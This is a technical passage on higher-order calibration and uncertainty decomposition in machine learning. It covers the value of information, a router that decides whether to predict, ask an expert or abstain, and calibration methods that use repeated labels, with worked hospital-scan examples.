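Wen and colleagues also describe a gambler choosing among slot machines. All but one pay 1 with probability 0.5 on every play. The last is equally likely to always pay 1 or never pay. All the machines have the same mean, but only the last is worth trying out, because one play reveals whether it always pays. If it pays, the gambler stays with it, and otherwise switches to another machine. Over ten plays, this earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25 on average, compared with 5 from the ordinary machines. A gambler who knows only the means can't tell which machine to try first.

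### Paying to learn more

We can put a value on such information without repeated plays. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y. If the true probability is p, the lowest achievable expected loss is

G(p) = min over a of [ p·ℓ(1, a) + (1 − p)·ℓ(0, a) ].

A decision-maker who acts on the forecast alone has an expected loss of G(m), while one who learns p first has an expected loss of E[G(p)]. The difference is the value of learning p, and it equals the reducible uncertainty for the entropy function G. Under the 0-1 loss, this value is 0 in scenario 1 and 0.5 in scenario 2. A hospital that can pay a fee of 0.2 to learn the true probability should therefore do so only in scenario 2.

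*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the value of a prediction in the same way, as the reduction in expected loss from using it.

Whether the hospital needs the spread of the forecast depends on what the fee buys. Learning the next doctor's reading in advance would remove all the uncertainty, so it would be worth 0.5 in both scenarios, and the hospital could calculate that value from the mean forecast alone. The spread matters when the information would remove only the reducible part of the uncertainty.

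Pearl discusses a medical example in which the same probability leads to different decisions. A patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of gastric cancer because that is the rate among the clinic's patients. The doctor may want to ask many questions before doing anything. Once the patient has answered them, the doctor may be willing to perform an endoscopy even if the probability is still 10%.

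The value of information explains why. Suppose an unnecessary endoscopy has a loss of 1 and a missed cancer a loss of 19, so the threshold for an endoscopy is a 5% risk. Suppose also that the answers to the questions would separate these patients into 80% with a 2% risk and 20% with a 42% risk. Without the answers, the best policy is to examine everyone, and the average loss is 0.9. With them, the doctor examines only the high-risk patients, and the average loss falls to 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.42, so the value of asking the questions is 0.48. If a patient's risk is still 10% after all the questions, there is no more information to gain, and an endoscopy is the best choice.

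For this value to count as reducible uncertainty, the record x must include the patient's answers, even though the first forecast doesn't use them. The doctor must also be able to get those answers. Pearl imagines a patient who refuses to answer anything, and notes that the refusal doesn't make the 10% estimate any more certain. The spread stays the same but no longer affects the decision, so the doctor should go ahead with the endoscopy.

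Often we can't learn the true probability, but we can take another reading. The table shows how much one extra reading reduces the expected 0-1 loss when predicting the reading after it. All five groups have a mean probability of 0.5.

| Group of scans | Chance that two readings are both 1 | Value of one extra reading | Value of the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
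| Scenario 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Group A | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In group A, for example, a first reading of 1 raises the probability that the next is 1 from 0.5 to 0.29/0.5 = 0.58. The expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.42, so the reading is worth 0.08.

The payoff from buying one reading and then predicting the next depends on two outcomes, so second-order calibration is enough to estimate the expected payoff correctly. A plan that buys j readings first needs calibration of order j + 1. The last column corresponds to buying unlimited readings, and estimating the expected payoff correctly for every decision then takes full higher-order calibration. One reading is worth the same in groups A and B, but it is worth as much as knowing the true probability only in group B, where one reading is enough for the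 clear scans and no number of readings helps with the ambiguous ones.

### The right price for every decision

This gives a practical meaning to the equivalence theorem of Ahdritz and colleagues, by which a forecaster is higher-order calibrated exactly when its irreducible part is correct for every concave G on every level set. Each concave G is the lowest achievable loss in some decision about one outcome. So a forecaster whose mean is right on every level set is higher-order calibrated exactly when it gives the correct value of learning the true probability for every such decision. The condition on the mean is necessary because a forecaster that is certain of 0.2 when every true probability is 0.7 correctly gives that information a value of zero for every decision, but is not higher-order calibrated.

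The Brier loss gives only an average over decisions with different thresholds. If an unnecessary cast has a loss of c and omitting a needed one has a loss of 1 − c, the threshold for action is c. As Schneider and colleagues recall, the squared error of a forecast is twice its average decision loss when c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Because the Brier loss here is scaled by four, reducible Brier uncertainty is eight times the average value of information over all thresholds. In scenario 2, the value of information at threshold c is half the smaller of c and 1 − c. This averages 0.125, so reducible Brier uncertainty is 1.

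How much a hospital gains from learning the true probability depends on its own threshold for applying a cast. Groups A and B have the same reducible Brier uncertainty, 0.16. With a loss of 4 for a missed cast and 1 for an unnecessary one, learning the true probability is worth nothing in group A, because both 0.3 and 0.7 are above the threshold of 0.2 and the hospital would apply a cast either way. In group B it is worth 0.08, because the hospital would not apply casts to the clear negatives. Under the 0-1 loss the order reverses, and the information is worth 0.20 in group A and 0.08 in group B. Schneider and colleagues criticize the Brier loss as a general measure because it gives all thresholds equal weight, while many real decisions have lopsided losses. The same criticism applies to using Brier uncertainty to decide where to buy information.

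### Ambiguity aversion

Dislike of unknown odds gives some people a third reason to look beyond the mean. Many would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix, even if they can choose the colour. This preference, known from the Ellsberg paradox, conflicts with Savage's theory because no single probability for the second urn explains it. *On rereading Savage* (2021) lists later theories of ambiguous beliefs, including work by Schmeidler and by Gilboa and Schmeidler. One common rule is to consider a set of plausible probabilities and choose the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff.

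Whether this is rational is disputed. Savage considers choices that violate his postulates to be mistakes that a person should want to correct. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, replies that Savage's case for the postulates relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so how people actually choose can't be dismissed as irrelevant.

A higher-order calibrated forecast gives little reason to use the worst-case rule. In scenario 2, suppose a bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the next reading calls for a cast. Someone who assumes the worse of the two possible probabilities, 0 and 1, will refuse the bet and give up an average gain of 0.1 per scan. But the two kinds of scan are equally common, and the forecast gives them equal weight, so the bet is more like a draw from the urn with 50 balls of each colour. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the forecast is calibrated,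 as with the first images from a new scanner.

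## Predict, ask an expert or abstain: a proved guarantee and its tests

A hospital can decide when to pay for an expert's answer if it knows how much that answer would reduce its expected loss. Peale and colleagues build a decision rule that compares this reduction with the fee and can also choose to give no answer. They assume a cheap, imperfect forecaster, called the weak model, and an oracle that returns the true probability of a case for a fee. The weak model might be a small language model, and the oracle a much larger one or a panel of doctors. A router is a rule that chooses whether to use the weak model's prediction, ask the oracle or abstain.

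### Three actions and their costs

Let f(x) be the weak model's forecast for case x, α the fee for the oracle and β the penalty for abstaining, such as the cost of calling a patient back for a new scan. For a proper loss with entropy function G, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Predict with the weak model | L(f*(x), f(x)) |
| Ask the oracle | G(f*(x)) + α |
| Abstain | β |

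The irreducible loss, G(f*(x)), remains even with the oracle's answer. The reducible loss is the rest of the weak model's expected loss, L(f*(x), f(x)) − G(f*(x)). Since predicting and asking both incur the irreducible loss, it cancels when we compare them, and asking is cheaper exactly when the reducible loss exceeds α. This gives a short decision tree:

- If the reducible loss is at least α, don't predict. Abstain if the irreducible loss is at least β − α, and otherwise ask.
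- If the reducible loss is below α, don't ask. Abstain if the two losses add up to at least β, and otherwise predict.

The next table applies this to the scans with a 50% forecast, using the 0-1 loss, a fee of 0.2 and an abstention penalty of 0.4. The costs are averages per scan.

| | Predict | Ask | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: every scan ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.4 | Abstain |
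| Scenario 2: half clear yes, half clear no | 0.5 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.4 | Ask |

A hospital that has only the mean forecast can calculate the loss from predicting or abstaining, but not from asking an expert. If the two scenarios are equally common and the hospital can't tell them apart, asking has an average loss of 0.45, so its best policy is to always abstain, with a loss of 0.4. If it could tell them apart, it could reduce its average loss to 0.3.

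If there is no oracle to ask, the rule is to abstain when the total expected loss is at least β. First-order calibration is enough for that, so the spread of a forecast matters only when asking is possible. If abstaining is not an option, the choice between predicting and asking depends only on the reducible loss. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) derives a similar threshold for a Bayesian model, which declines to predict when its expected regret (the expected excess over the loss of the best possible predictor) is greater than a fixed penalty. The model computes this regret from its own posterior, so the regret can be wrong if the model is misspecified.

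### A guarantee for every loss and every price

The hospital can't compute the reducible loss of a single scan without already knowing f*(x). Peale and colleagues therefore use a higher-order forecaster F with the same level sets as the weak model. For each level set, their router calculates the average cost of each action as if F(x) were the true mixture, and takes the cheapest. They prove that if F is ε-higher-order calibrated, then

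average cost of the router ≤ average cost of the best forecast-only rule + Bε

for every proper loss with values between 0 and B, every fee and every abstention penalty. A forecast-only rule takes the same action on all cases with the same forecast.

If ε is 0.02, the router's excess cost per case is at most 0.02 under the 0-1 loss and 0.08 under the scaled Brier loss, whose maximum is 4. The same F works for all losses and prices, because the router uses them only to compare the three costs. If the oracle's fee doubles, the hospital repeats that comparison without retraining anything. But the logarithmic loss has no upper bound, so the theorem covers it only if forecasts stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

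The proof first shows that a small change in the true probability can't change the costs much. Suppose the forecast is fixed at q and the true probability moves from p to p′. The expected loss then changes by

|p − p′| · |ℓ(1, q) − ℓ(0, q)| ≤ B|p − p′|.

The L1 distance between the two probabilities is 2|p − p′|, so the loss changes by at most B/2 per unit of distance. The irreducible loss obeys the same limit, because

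G(p) − G(p′) ≤ L(p, p′) − L(p′, p′) ≤ B|p − p′|.

The first inequality holds because the loss is proper. Swapping p and p′ bounds the change in the other direction.

The next step uses Wasserstein duality, by which the Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between a function's averages under the two, taken over all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. F(x) and the true mixture are at most ε apart on each level set, so the router's estimates for predicting and asking are each off by at most Bε/2, while the loss from abstaining is known exactly.

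Finally, the router takes the action with the lowest estimated loss. The true loss of that action is at most Bε/2 above its estimate. Its estimate is no higher than the best action's estimate, which is at most Bε/2 above the best action's true loss. The chosen action's true loss is therefore at most Bε above the best action's, and averaging over the level sets completes the proof.

The proof doesn't require the weak model to be calibrated. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to scans whose true probability is 0.3. Under the 0-1 loss, the expected loss is 0.7 for predicting and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for asking, so the router correctly asks. But the hospital could change the forecast to 0.3 for free, which would reduce the expected loss from predicting to 0.3. The theorem takes the forecasts as given, so a hospital should recalibrate them before it pays for experts.

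### What the guarantee assumes

Even the best rule that uses only the forecast can do much worse than making the best decision for each case. For a choice between predicting and asking, Peale and colleagues prove that the gap within a group is at most half the average absolute deviation of the reducible loss from its mean, and equals that bound at some fee. In the earlier class of 400 scans with a forecast of 0.5, half are ambiguous and half are clear. Under the scaled Brier loss, the reducible loss is 0 for each ambiguous scan and 1 for each clear one. With a fee of 0.5, predicting for all the scans adds an average of 0.5 per scan to the irreducible loss, as does asking about all of them. Asking only about the clear scans would add 0.25.

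The groups can also depend on the input. In one synthetic test, the true probability was constant at 0.5 over one range of inputs and oscillated around 0.5 over another, too fast for the weak model to follow. The model's forecasts were similar in both ranges, but an oracle could help only where the probability oscillated. The best rule for ten groups based on the input outperformed the best rule for thirty groups based on the forecast.

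The theorem also requires the weak model to give a single forecast throughout each level set of F. Suppose F puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1 for every scan in scenario 2, while the weak model correctly gives 0.9 to each clear yes and 0.1 to each clear no. The model's calls are always right, but a router that combines F with a forecast of 0.9 estimates a 0-1 loss of 0.5 and asks the oracle. Replacing the model's forecasts with the group mean of 0.5 would satisfy the condition but raise the model's actual loss from 0 to 0.5. Peale and colleagues advise against this replacement when the weak model is already good. Their practical version instead records which forecast goes with which labels.

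The oracle assumption is easier to relax. Peale and colleagues extend the theorem to any expert whose expected loss is a known function of the true probability. For example, the hospital might ask one doctor and adopt that doctor's reading. The expected 0-1 loss is then 2p(1 − p), the rate at which two doctors disagree. The bound on the excess cost becomes the larger of Bε and 2γε, where γ is the most the expert's expected loss can change per unit of distance. For a single doctor under 0-1 loss, γ is 1, so the bound is 2ε.

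This extension doesn't cover a specialist who reads children's scans well and adults' scans badly, because the specialist's loss can differ between two scans with the same true probability. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) addresses such experts by weighting each possible label according to the expert's loss on it. The resulting rule defers on ambiguous cases only when the ambiguity favours the expert.

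"Reducible" also refers only to what this oracle can remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an example in which the prediction depends on a hidden binary variable. The training data are unrelated to this variable, so no amount of such data reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from another source reveals the variable's value. Similarly, a hospital could have a high reducible loss that an expert would remove but another million ordinary scans would not.

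Finally, the cases a router handles must resemble those used to calibrate it. If a router calibrated in scenario 2 is used in the clinic described earlier, where every scan with a 50% forecast is ambiguous, it still sends every one to an expert, for a loss of 0.7 each, when abstaining would give a loss of 0.4.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, report that mildly corrupting photographs from ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, lowered accuracy by 27%. The corruption was at the second severity level of a standard test. A router that relied on losses measured on the clean photographs would underestimate the loss from predicting on the corrupted ones.

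A forecaster's own uncertainty won't necessarily be higher for cases unlike its training data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, trained 17 methods on data about white wines and tested whether their epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines. Most methods did well when the red wines were far from the training data. The researchers then selected red and white test wines at equal distances from the training data. On these wines, the two methods with the best uncertainty estimates in the main benchmark scored 0.53 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A classifier trained to distinguish red from white scored 0.95, so the two kinds of wine were still recognisably different.

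### How many labels the router needs

For the Brier loss, two independent labels per case are enough, because they determine both the total and the irreducible loss.

Under the 0-1 loss, even three labels per case can leave the best action undetermined. In group C, half the scans have a true probability of 0.25 and half have 0.75. In group D, 75% of the scans have a true probability of 0.5, 12.5% have 0 and 12.5% have 1. Groups C and D share their first three moments, as groups A and B do. The table shows the costs with a fee of 0.2, assuming that abstaining costs more than 0.5.

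| Group | Value of the true probability | Predict | Ask | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Ask |
| D | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.575 | Predict |

A hospital with only three labels per scan therefore can't tell which action is right. Always asking an expert wastes 0.075 per scan in group D, while never asking wastes 0.05 per scan in group C. Asking about a random 40% of scans minimizes the worst-case waste, which is then 0.03 per scan in either group. A fourth label per scan would distinguish the groups.

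These losses are far below the theorem's limit. The two groups are 0.5 apart in Wasserstein distance, so the theorem limits the loss from a router mistaking D for C to 0.5 per scan. The actual loss is 0.075.

The difficulty also depends on the kind of expert. If the expert is a single doctor, the expected 0-1 loss is 2p(1 − p), which averages 0.375 in both groups. A fee of 0.2 raises the total expected loss from asking to 0.575, so the hospital should predict in both groups. Because 2p(1 − p) is quadratic in p, two labels per scan are enough to estimate this expert's expected loss correctly, but not the oracle's.

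Treating the shares of a few labels as true probabilities can also lead to the wrong action. If every scan is ambiguous and has two labels, 0.25 of the irreducible 0-1 loss of 0.5 appears reducible. At a fee of 0.2, the router would send every scan to an expert and gain nothing. Peale and colleagues recommend unbiased estimates when there are few labels, but use the plain shares in their experiments for simplicity.

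### Tests on synthetic and human-labelled data

Peale and colleagues first tested whether the router avoids wasting oracle queries on ambiguous cases. They ranked the test cases by each method's estimate of how much the oracle would help, then plotted the average loss against the share of cases sent to the oracle. The loss falls steeply at first if the ranking is good and in a straight line if it is random. One competing method ranked cases by total uncertainty, and another was a supervised router trained to predict the reducible loss directly.

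In the main synthetic test, each input was a single number and the true probability followed a wave, with irreducible uncertainty that varied across inputs. The researchers trained a small neural network on 10,000 cases with one label each, calibrated the router on 5,000 cases with 100 labels each, and evaluated it on another 500,000 cases. Ranking by estimated reducible loss clearly beat ranking by total uncertainty, even after they had calibrated the weak model in the ordinary sense. Ranking by total uncertainty used many of the oracle calls on cases that were close to coin tosses.

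They then used three datasets with several human labels per case:

| Dataset | Task | Labels per case | Weak model | Cases for calibration and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Name the object in a small photograph | At least 47 | Image network, 87% accurate | 5,000 and 5,000 |
| SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 5 | BERT language model, 85% accurate | 5,000 and 5,000 |
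| ChaosNLI | The same, with more disagreement among annotators | 100 | RoBERTa language model | Half each of 3,113 |

The router grouped cases by the model's most likely class and its confidence in that class. With the weak models as trained, it performed significantly better than ranking by total uncertainty. After the researchers recalibrated the weak models, most of the methods came close to the best possible ranking of these groups, and the router's advantage largely disappeared. Peale and colleagues conclude that most of the earlier gain came from correcting miscalibrated forecasts rather than from separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

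The SNLI result is the hardest to interpret because the test uses the shares of each answer among only five labels per case as the oracle's answer. For a yes-or-no question with a true probability of 0.5, these shares would give an average irreducible 0-1 loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. The simulated oracle's answers therefore contain information about the particular annotators' labels that no real expert could have, which makes asking look more useful than it is. ChaosNLI has 100 labels per case, so it is much less affected, and the gain was small there too.

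The second experiment changed the loss after training. On SNLI, a supervised router trained to predict the reducible logarithmic loss performed about as well as the higher-order router under that loss. It performed worse under losses that differed more from that one, while the higher-order router still performed well. The higher-order router can adapt because it recalculates losses from the stored labels, whereas the supervised router keeps predicting the loss it learned. If the loss never changes, the supervised router can be the better choice, and it outperformed the higher-order router on some datasets.

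The third experiment allowed all three actions, with a fee of 0.05 and abstention penalties from 0.1 to 0.8. On SNLI, the three-way router had a lower cost than versions that couldn't abstain or couldn't ask. On the other datasets, its cost was lower than theirs or close to it. An extra option can't raise the cost if the estimates are accurate, so this result mainly confirms that the estimates were accurate enough. The restricted versions used the same calibrated estimates, so the experiment doesn't show how much calibration improves a three-way rule.

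### Why the separation gained so little

Ranking by total loss is as good as ranking by reducible loss whenever the two put cases in the same order. This happens if the irreducible and reducible parts rise and fall together, or if the irreducible part hardly varies. In all three human-labelled datasets, Peale and colleagues found that the total and irreducible losses were highly correlated across groups, although the irreducible loss varied considerably from case to case. They suspect that this correlation came from either the training of the weak models or the way they grouped the cases.

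One of their synthetic functions shows how training can have this effect. The true probability is 0 for low inputs and 1 for high inputs, and in the middle it oscillates rapidly between 0 and 1. A model that can't follow the oscillation forecasts about 0.5 in the middle and close to 0 or 1 elsewhere. Under the scaled Brier loss, the irreducible and reducible parts both average 0.5 in the middle and are close to 0 elsewhere. Total uncertainty therefore identifies the cases worth asking about, and separating the two parts adds almost nothing.

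Peale and colleagues relate their finding to earlier results by Mucsányi and colleagues, who examined twelve methods that produce a distribution over probabilities. For each method, they split the entropy into its two parts and measured the rank correlation between the parts, which is 1 when both rank the images in the same order. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10, the image dataset behind CIFAR-10H. They concluded that the standard formulas fail to separate the two uncertainties. They also compared annotator disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates, and estimated from this that the data themselves could explain a correlation of at most 0.45.

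However, errors in those epistemic estimates can hide part of the real correlation, so the true limit may be higher. A high correlation also doesn't by itself show that a method has failed. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue that if the true uncertainties in a dataset are correlated, accurate estimates must be correlated too. They propose testing methods by changing one uncertainty while holding the other fixed. When they enlarged the training set, which should leave the irreducible uncertainty unchanged, the estimates of it usually increased, so the methods did confuse the two uncertainties to some extent.

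In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) provide the best later evidence on the null result. They used annotators' answers as the true probabilities, so they could calculate each model's actual reducible loss instead of relying on the model's own estimate. On CIFAR-10H, the rank correlation was 0.87 between actual irreducible and reducible loss, and 0.99 between total and reducible loss, so even perfectly separating reducible from irreducible loss could hardly have improved the ranking. This explains why Peale and colleagues saw so little gain on the same dataset, and suggests that the cause was the data and the trained models more than the router.

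The correlation between total and reducible loss was weaker when the models learned from all the annotators' answers instead of one label per image. Across a collection of image datasets that includes plankton and tree species, the median correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.76, and the median share of the loss that was reducible fell from 59% to 37%. On two datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6, the correlation fell to about 0.5. Separating the uncertainties could matter there, but existing methods gained little from it. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method was from the best possible trade-offs between total and reducible loss, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. The best weighted combination of a method's two estimates was typically only 4% closer to optimal than its best single estimate on Pig, and 9% closer on Treeversity#6. The comparison covers standard methods such as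 ensembles and dropout, so it doesn't show how well a forecaster calibrated on repeated labels would do on these datasets.

Two other results suggest that separation is possible. Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, combined the inputs of 13 real datasets with artificial outcomes so that they knew the correct uncertainties. The irreducible part and the spread of plausible true functions had an average rank correlation of only 0.42. For most methods, the correlation between the two estimates was within about 0.15 of the correct value, and the researchers concluded that the confusion was less severe than the 2024 benchmark had suggested. But most methods tracked the spread better than they tracked the model's actual excess loss, which also includes systematic error and is the quantity a router needs.

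*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a language model with a separate component trained to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Removing this component reduced the correlation for the aleatoric estimate from 0.785 to 0.356 but didn't change the correlation for the epistemic estimate. Disagreement within an ensemble didn't replace the missing training signal, which supports collecting several labels per case.

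Even when total loss ranks the cases perfectly, it doesn't show where to stop asking. Suppose three groups of scans have total losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If half of each loss is reducible, a hospital facing a fee of 0.2 should ask only about the first group, where the oracle saves 0.25. If only a fifth is reducible, the ranking is the same, but the oracle saves at most 0.1 and the hospital should never ask. The curves in the first experiment don't show this difference because they use the best threshold in hindsight for every method. Paplhám and colleagues found reducible shares from 5% to 71%, depending on the dataset and how they trained the models. A hospital that ranks its scans by total loss therefore still needs repeated readings of some of them to find out which are worth the fee.

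## Methods that calibrate with repeated outcomes

Suppose a hospital has several independent readings for some of its scans and wants a forecaster whose spread it can trust. It can train a new model to predict a scan's whole set of readings, called a snapshot, or use the snapshots to correct its existing model's forecasts. Ahdritz and colleagues describe both approaches. Ciosek and colleagues add a way to correct forecasts without sorting the scans into bins.

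### Training a model on pairs

Johnson and colleagues train their model on questions that each have two independent expert answers. The model predicts the first answer, then is given that answer and predicts the second. Training minimizes the total log loss over both answers, where the log loss for each is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer.

With this loss alone, the model can learn when to use the first reading. In scenario 2, a model that can't yet tell the clear scans apart gives the first reading a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. The second reading adds another bit if the model ignores the first, but nothing if it predicts a repeat with certainty. In scenario 1, a model that stays at 0.5 has an average loss of 2 bits per pair, while one that gives a repeat a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 2.74. Cheating therefore lowers the loss on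 clear scans the model hasn't learned to separate and raises it on ambiguous ones. If the model later learns to recognise the clear scans, it can predict both readings from the scan alone, and cheating no longer lowers the loss.

Once we have trained the model, we can give it a hypothetical first reading instead of a real one. If its forecast for a scan is 0.5 and rises to 0.8 when we supply a reading of 1, its estimate of the variance is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

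Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is second-order calibrated if and only if it uses the first answer to predict the second whenever this improves its predictions. This holds because a pair of answers is an outcome, and the log loss is strictly proper for it. If pairs occurred with different frequencies from the forecast among the inputs that receive that forecast, we could lower the loss by replacing the forecast with those frequencies. A model whose loss can't be lowered this way must therefore be calibrated on pairs.

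Real training can fall short of this in two ways. The network may not be flexible enough to make every such replacement. It may also memorize its training scans, so that the first reading of a scan no longer helps it predict the second. It can then learn to ignore the first reading even though it still lacks information about new scans. The calibration check therefore has to use pairs of readings from scans not used in training.

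### A bound on wrong answers

Pairs also limit how often a model gives an answer that no expert would give. Take all the questions on which the model makes the same forecast, and let p be the true probability of a particular answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the share of questions with p > 0 is at least E[p]²/E[p²]. For a calibrated model, E[p] is the forecast P(1) that an expert gives this answer, and E[p²] is the forecast that two experts both give it, P(1) × P(1 | 1). Therefore

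share of questions with p = 0 ≤ 1 − P(1)/P(1 | 1).

In the earlier example about a digit of π, suppose every expert would name the digit but the model hasn't learned it. The model gives "7" a probability of 0.1, which rises to 1 after it sees an expert answer "7". The ratio is 0.1, so up to 90% of such answers could be wrong, which is exactly the error rate of guessing a digit at random. Now suppose the model has learned that the digit is 7, but half the experts would name it and half would only say that it is odd. The model gives "7" a probability of 0.5 both before and after it sees an expert answer "7", so the ratio is 1 and the bound is zero.

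Johnson and colleagues use the bound to decide when a model should withhold its answer. If it answers only when the ratio is at least 0.95, at most 5% of its answers will be ones that no expert would give. The rule doesn't filter out experts' errors, because an answer that a few experts give by mistake still counts as possible.

The bound is also fragile when the answer is rare. Suppose an answer has an average probability of 0.01 across a group of questions. If every question has p = 0.01, the answer is always possible. If 1% of the questions have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0, the answer is wrong for the other 99%. The distributions of pairs in these two groups are only 0.02 apart in Wasserstein distance, so a model with a small calibration error on pairs could fail to distinguish them at all. This problem affects most full-sentence answers, which have probabilities far below 0.01.

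Johnson and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous photographs, artificial language questions and a navigation task in which the model sees only part of the environment. On all three, the amount of cheating accurately estimated what the models hadn't learned and outperformed existing techniques, which tend to be overconfident when a model is too simple for its data. If both experts in the navigation task see the whole map, cheating measures the information missing from the model's view as well as its failure to learn.

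### Larger snapshots as classes

The same idea works for snapshots of any size. Ahdritz and colleagues treat each possible snapshot as a class and train an ordinary classifier to predict the class. Five yes-or-no readings give six classes, from "no doctor calls for a cast" to "all five do". A classifier that is calibrated in the ordinary sense on these six classes is fifth-order calibrated, so any method that achieves ordinary calibration for many classes can also achieve fifth-order calibration.

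The number of classes soon becomes a problem, because ℓ possible outcomes and k labels per case give C(k + ℓ − 1, k) different snapshots. With ten outcomes, there are 55 classes for two labels, 715 for four and 92,378 for ten. Most of these classes will never occur in the training data. The log loss also ignores how similar the classes are. If the true count is three calls out of five, a model that puts most of its probability on four gets the same loss as one that puts most of it on zero, provided both give three the same probability.

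The classifier's output also isn't guaranteed to be consistent with a mixture. It could forecast more disagreement between doctors than any mixture allows, and we would then have to replace the forecast with the nearest one that a mixture does allow before using it.

In return, direct training lets the model form new level sets. Suppose half of the scans with a 50% forecast are ambiguous because they are blurred, and the other half are sharp but hard for the model to read. A model trained on pairs can learn that readings of blurred scans often disagree, and give the two kinds different distributions. A correction that groups scans only by their original forecast has to give both kinds the same distribution.

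### Correcting an existing model bin by bin

The second method leaves the model alone. Ahdritz and colleagues use the following steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on cases with one label each.
2. Sort new cases into bins according to the model's forecasts.
3. Collect k independent labels for each of these new cases.
4. For each case, compute the share of labels for each outcome.
5. In each bin, replace the model's forecast with the collection of these shares, all equally weighted.

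For example, consider again the class of 400 scans of which 200 are ambiguous, 100 are a clear yes and 100 are a clear no. With five readings per scan, we would expect these shares:

| Share of doctors who call for a cast | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of scans | 106 | 31 | 63 | 63 | 31 | 106 |
| Brier entropy of the share | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0 |

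Every new scan in this bin gets a forecast with about 27% of its weight on 0, 8% on 0.2 and so on. The forecast is fifth-order calibrated apart from chance variation in the sample, whatever the original model. The method also gives the same distribution to all scans with the same original forecast, so it satisfies the level-set condition in Peale and colleagues' routing guarantee.

To bound the chance variation, let M be the number of possible snapshots. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the collected snapshots are within a Wasserstein distance of ε of the true distribution, with a failure probability of at most δ, if the bin contains at least

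2(M ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε²

cases. For two outcomes and five labels, M = 6. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2 × (4.16 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 1,431 cases. For ten outcomes, M = 2,002 and the bound is about 278,000. The next table gives the same calculation for other snapshot sizes.

| Labels per case | Snapshots possible, two outcomes | Cases per bin | Snapshots possible, ten outcomes | Cases per bin |
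|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1,016 | 55 | 8,224 |
| 5 | 6 | 1,431 | 2,002 | 278,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,125 | 92,378 | 12.8 million |
| 50 | 51 | 7,670 | 12.6 billion | 1.7 trillion |

With two outcomes, more labels per case do not require more cases, and the increase in these figures is an artefact of the proof. The proof bounds the error in the frequency of every possible set of snapshots, and the number of sets doubles with each new kind of snapshot. With two outcomes, the shares lie on a line, and the Wasserstein distance is at most twice the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with n cases per bin, the probability that this gap exceeds t is at most 2exp(−2nt²) for any distribution. Setting t = 0.05 gives 738 cases per bin, whether each case has two labels or fifty.

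There is no such shortcut for ten outcomes. Ahdritz and colleagues mention an alternative bound for large k that depends on the number of outcomes instead of the number of labels, but it grows roughly like 1/ε raised to a power proportional to the number of outcomes, so it isn't much help with ten. Their experiment on photographs used 5,000 cases for 100 bins, an average of 50 per bin, which is too few for either bound to give a guarantee. The method can still work well at that size because people agree on most photographs and only a few kinds of snapshot are common.

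The method remains weak in bins with few cases. Ahdritz and colleagues also tried it on an artificial yes-or-no task from Johnson and colleagues, in which the true probability varies with a single number, in places too quickly for the model to fit. After they calibrated the model on 5,000 cases with ten labels each, the Wasserstein distance in the worst bin was 0.40 ± 0.23, compared with 0.96 for forecasters that ignored the input. Leaving out the noisiest 5% of bins reduced the distance to 0.21.

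### The bias in raw shares

The forecast in the last example has a more systematic error. Half the scans are ambiguous and half are clear, so the true irreducible Brier uncertainty is 0.5, but the average entropy of the shares in the table is (62.5 × 0.64 + 125 × 0.96)/400 = 0.4. Collecting more scans won't remove this error, because the table already uses expected numbers.

To see where the missing 0.1 went, take a scan with true probability p and let s be the share of 1s among k readings. The average of s² is p² + p(1 − p)/k, so

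E[4s(1 − s)] = 4p(1 − p)(1 − 1/k).

Using raw shares therefore multiplies the irreducible part by 1 − 1/k. The estimate is zero with one reading per scan, half the true value with two, and 80% of it with five. Raw shares count the missing amount as reducible uncertainty, so the split in the example becomes 0.4 irreducible and 0.6 reducible instead of 0.5 each.

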